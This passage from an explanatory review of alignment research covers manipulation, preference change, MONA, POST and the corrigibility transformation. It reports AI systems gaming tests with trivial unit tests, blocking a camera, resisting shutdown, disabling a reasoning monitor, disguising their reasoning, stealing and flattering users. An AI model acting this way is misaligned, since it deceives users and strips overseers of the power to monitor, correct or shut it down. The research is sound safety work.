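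The definition also has a problem when an agent talks to more than one person. If a weather service warns a town about a storm that then turns away, some shopkeepers will have boarded up their windows and lost a day's trade. Judged with full knowledge of what happens, the warning counts as manipulation because it influenced them in a way that hurt them. The commenter who raised this objection thought the definition would cover nearly everything anyone says to a group. Judging the warning by what the service knew at the time would help, but a sound warning that predictably hurts a few listeners would still count as manipulation.

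Ward, Everitt and colleagues mention a rival definition, "intentional and covert influence", which depends on how the influence works rather than on its effect. In the game studied by Sumers and colleagues, a speaker lied to help the listener pick the best object. The lie fits this definition because it was deliberate and hidden, but judged by its effect it was cooperation. An open threat harms its target but doesn't fit the definition, because it hides nothing. One reader objected that "covert" is too subjective to build in, because any message will appeal to somebody's biases or emotions.

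The definition by effect also requires someone to know the person's utility. Observers usually infer this from the person's behaviour, but manipulation makes that evidence unreliable. The same post proves that if a manipulator could make a person do anything, and doesn't care which people end up doing what, an observer can learn nothing about the person's preferences from their behaviour. This holds even if no manipulation happens, as long as the observer can't rule it out.

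### When the person's own standard changes

Judging influence by a person's utility also assumes that this utility stays the same. Carroll and colleagues study what happens when it doesn't. In the usual model of a series of decisions, a fixed reward function scores every step. They replace it with one that depends on the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions:

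R_θ(s, a, s′)

This is the score a person in cognitive state θ gives to action a when it takes the world from s to s′. An action can change θ as well as the world, so the AI can change the standard people use to judge its actions.

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob scores the theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer, who scores them at 100. If the AI then does nothing, Bob returns to his old self. Inaction scores 0. An AI that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them gets −100 + 100 = 0 from showing the theories for two steps, and 100 from showing them for three. It therefore converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

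The original Bob wants the AI never to show him such material, even if he should come to believe it. The converted Bob wants to see it always, even if he should stop believing it. Since no plan is best by both standards, someone has to decide whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Converts Bob if it plans three steps ahead |
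| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Converts Bob even if it plans one step ahead |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Can lock in whatever views they started with |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping them improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not change how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
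| Myopic reward | The person now, for the present step only | Can still favour harmful influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | The person in a state of mind that the designers consider right | Designers have to choose that state |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

Path-specific objectives are close to the natural shifts reward. Ordinary training on human ratings resembles the final reward, because raters judge an answer after it may already have persuaded them.

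Even an AI that always serves a person's initial preferences can still end up changing that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now scores every step at −10.

Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent bad influence either. Clickbait pleases readers now and disappoints them later, so a recommender that plans one step ahead will show it, though one that plans further would avoid it. But planning further ahead also makes slower influence worthwhile, as it did with Bob. For simple settings where a person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first, Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward always favours changing the person once the AI plans far enough ahead,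 if the changed person gives a higher average score.

The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a plan only if every reachable version of the person likes it at least as much as having no AI. Among those plans, it picks one that no other improves on for every version. It would allow influence that all versions of the person welcome. In Bob's case the two versions disagree, so the AI does nothing.

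Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are very small and don't prove that a ninth objective would fail, but they give a reason to doubt that any formula of this kind can succeed. The same numbers that describe unwanted influence can also describe influence most people would welcome. Suppose the AI gives Bob piano lessons. He scores the first at −100, comes to love the piano, and scores every later lesson at 100. An objective based only on the scores can't allow the lessons while forbidding the conspiracy theories.

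They also assume that designers know exactly how each version of the person would judge every action. Real designers know much less, so the practical problem is harder. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Other researchers have looked for limits that don't require such a theory.

### MONA: leaving foresight to the overseer

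MONA, the training method that stopped a model from secretly signalling loan applicants' nationality to itself, scores each step by its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval. The approval restores some of the help that LCDT removes, such as asking which sport a user means by "football". Asking still has a penalty of 0.05, but an overseer who foresees the user's reply and expects the question to satisfy 95% of users can give it an approval of 0.95. The agent then asks, because the question scores 0.9 and an immediate answer scores 0.6.

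In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a Gemini 1.5 Flash model write ten tests for a programming task and then write code to pass them. An automatic judge scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for covering the whole problem. The model also earned more reward when its code passed more of the tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code, although both models had the same information to learn from.

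The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that training had something to improve, which makes the result harder to apply to ordinary models.

Their third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, and the episode should end when the camera sees the first one go in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box so it can push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushes in a single box, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, but they could still find a planning distance at which it did so without blocking the camera.

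A MONA agent considers how the overseer will react to its present step. It ignores what people do afterwards, except insofar as the overseer's approval already reflects it. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent sycophancy, which takes only a single step.

In two of the four jobs that Williams and colleagues tested, the conversation lasted only one reply. If the pharmacist's own rating served as the approval, a MONA chatbot would still encourage her. MONA should help more in the job about risky choices, where the model gained by talking people into something whose pleasant effects raised their later ratings. MONA gives the model no credit for those later ratings.

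The protection MONA gives depends on the size of each step. A single message is usually easier to judge than a finished business plan, so designers should make each step small enough for the overseer to assess. But even a small step by a very capable system might do serious damage.

MONA also limits what an agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it in advance. The researchers proposed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most cheating.

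### POST: ignoring only the time of shutdown

In 2025, Elliott Thornley proposed making an agent ignore only the effect of its actions on when it gets shut down. The proposal is called POST, short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent up to its shutdown. A POST agent prefers some lives to others of the same length, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths and chooses between them at random. Developers can train this by lowering the agent's reward when it keeps choosing the same length, in a setting where it can't remember its earlier choices.

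Choosing at random sounds dangerous when one of the options is to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that in practice every option leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, so the agent never faces a choice between two fixed lengths. Given some further assumptions about competent agents, it then scores each action as

score(a) = Σ_n w(n) · E[U | a, shutdown at time n]

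For each possible shutdown time n, a POST agent works out how well action a would turn out if shutdown happened then. It adds up the results using weights w(n) that don't depend on the action. LCDT similarly replaces a person's response with an average over a fixed prior, but POST uses fixed weights for only one variable, the shutdown time.

Two of Thornley's examples show how such an agent behaves. In one, it wants paperclips and can allow or resist a shutdown. In the other, it wants money for its user and can work or steal.

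| Action | Result if shutdown is early | Result if shutdown is late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Work | 1 | 101 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Steal | 2 | 102 | 0.99 | 3 |

An ordinary agent compares the expected results, so it resists shutdown and works honestly. A POST agent ignores the chance of early shutdown. Resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, so it allows the shutdown. But stealing earns one more dollar in either case, so it steals, even though its operators will almost certainly switch it off for stealing. Thornley replies that the operators can switch the agent off and then retrain it to care about the law.

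A POST agent still models every human response except its influence on when people shut it down. It won't spend effort persuading an operator to wait another week, and it won't use resources to cut the wire to its off switch, as an LCDT agent might. But it can deceive anyone for any other purpose. If trained on user ratings, it would still flatter the pharmacist. It might do so more boldly than an ordinary agent, because the risk of being discovered and shut down doesn't deter it.

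The protection works only when the agent would have to give something up to resist shutdown. An agent might build its factory on top of the off switch because that is the most convenient place, and so block shutdown without giving anything up. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

The rule also fails to guarantee that the agent allows shutdown if the agent treats surviving as evidence of its power. Suppose it thinks that if it resists and survives, it must be powerful enough to make many more paperclips. Resisting then looks better given a late shutdown and worse given an early one. Thornley expects such cases to matter little, because resisting with little effort and surviving would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would then put little effort into resisting and would rarely succeed.

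Thornley and others trained simple agents in small environments to choose lengths at random, and the method worked well there. A later paper by Carissa Cullen and others, which *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites, extends the idea to language models.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance so much that they should not be adopted without better evidence of the danger. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, all from 2025, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Instructing them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how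 to comply.

Thorstad is right that if an agent stops resisting after a clearer instruction, its earlier resistance is weak evidence of a looming catastrophe. But POST is meant for agents that don't reliably follow instructions, so better instructions wouldn't replace it.

### The corrigibility transformation: goals that accept updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a method for making an agent accept changes to its goal, including shutdown, without performing worse the rest of the time. The method starts by letting the agent choose, with every action, whether to accept or reject any update that arrives through an approved channel. Because it can reject updates without penalty, an agent that wants to keep its goal has no reason to spend effort on hiding or on disabling the channel.

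The next step is to change what the agent gets for each choice:

reward(a, accept) = Q(a, reject) + δ

reward(a, reject) = Q(a, reject)

Q(a, reject) is the agent's prediction of the long-run reward it would earn, by its original goal, if it took action a and rejected updates, and δ is a small bonus for accepting them. The agent maximises only this immediate reward, which it receives after choosing an action but before carrying it out.

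In one of Hudson's examples, a robot must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. It can first take a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reaching the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 1, a request comes half the time, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
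| Go straight, accept updates | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

Under its original goal, the robot goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. Under the transformed goal, it takes the same route but accepts shutdown if asked. It gets the bonus for being willing to shut down, whether or not a request arrives, so it has nothing to gain by provoking a request, unlike an agent whose reward for shutting down is too large.

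Hudson proves that an agent with the transformed goal performs the same as one with the original goal until someone requests an update, provided that the rest of the world responds the same way to both agents. Hudson also proves that no other goal that leads the agent to accept updates can produce better performance by the original goal's standard.

In a grid experiment, an agent had to pass two tiles that could send shutdown signals, one through an approved channel and the other through an unapproved one. The agent was supposed to disable only the unapproved tile. The transformed goal produced this behaviour most of the time, while ordinary training, rewards for accepting updates and a rule that forced acceptance almost never did.

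Hudson then gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating on the tests. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When a model learned that it could disable the monitor, it did so 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise the reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. But the models still cheated on 92% of tasks, slightly more than before.

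That is the intended result, because the transformation leaves the original goal unchanged and removes only the reasons to protect it. However, Hudson's experiment described the goal in the prompt rather than training it into the models, so the results mainly show that models can follow such a description.

The agent still models how people respond to everything it does, and it plans as far ahead as its original goal requires. It ignores only how approved updates would affect its plans. It therefore has no reason to deceive developers to escape retraining, but it can still deceive anyone when that serves the original goal. Unlike MONA, the method relies on the agent's foresight, so it preserves brilliant plans that no overseer would have approved, along with the schemes that MONA prevents. In the programming experiment, a transformed agent would still write trivial tests to make its later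 code look good.

Designers also have to choose the approved channels carefully. Someone who pulls the plug because the official button is broken is using an unapproved channel, and the agent may resist them, as the agent in the grid was supposed to. Hudson also warns that whoever controls an approved channel could redirect the agent to serve private interests.

The method could make the manipulative chatbots easier to correct. A chatbot with the transformed version of "get good ratings" would still encourage the pharmacist, but it would have no reason to hide this from its developers or to resist having its goal changed. The developers would still have to notice the problem first, and the standard tests missed it when only 2% of users were vulnerable.
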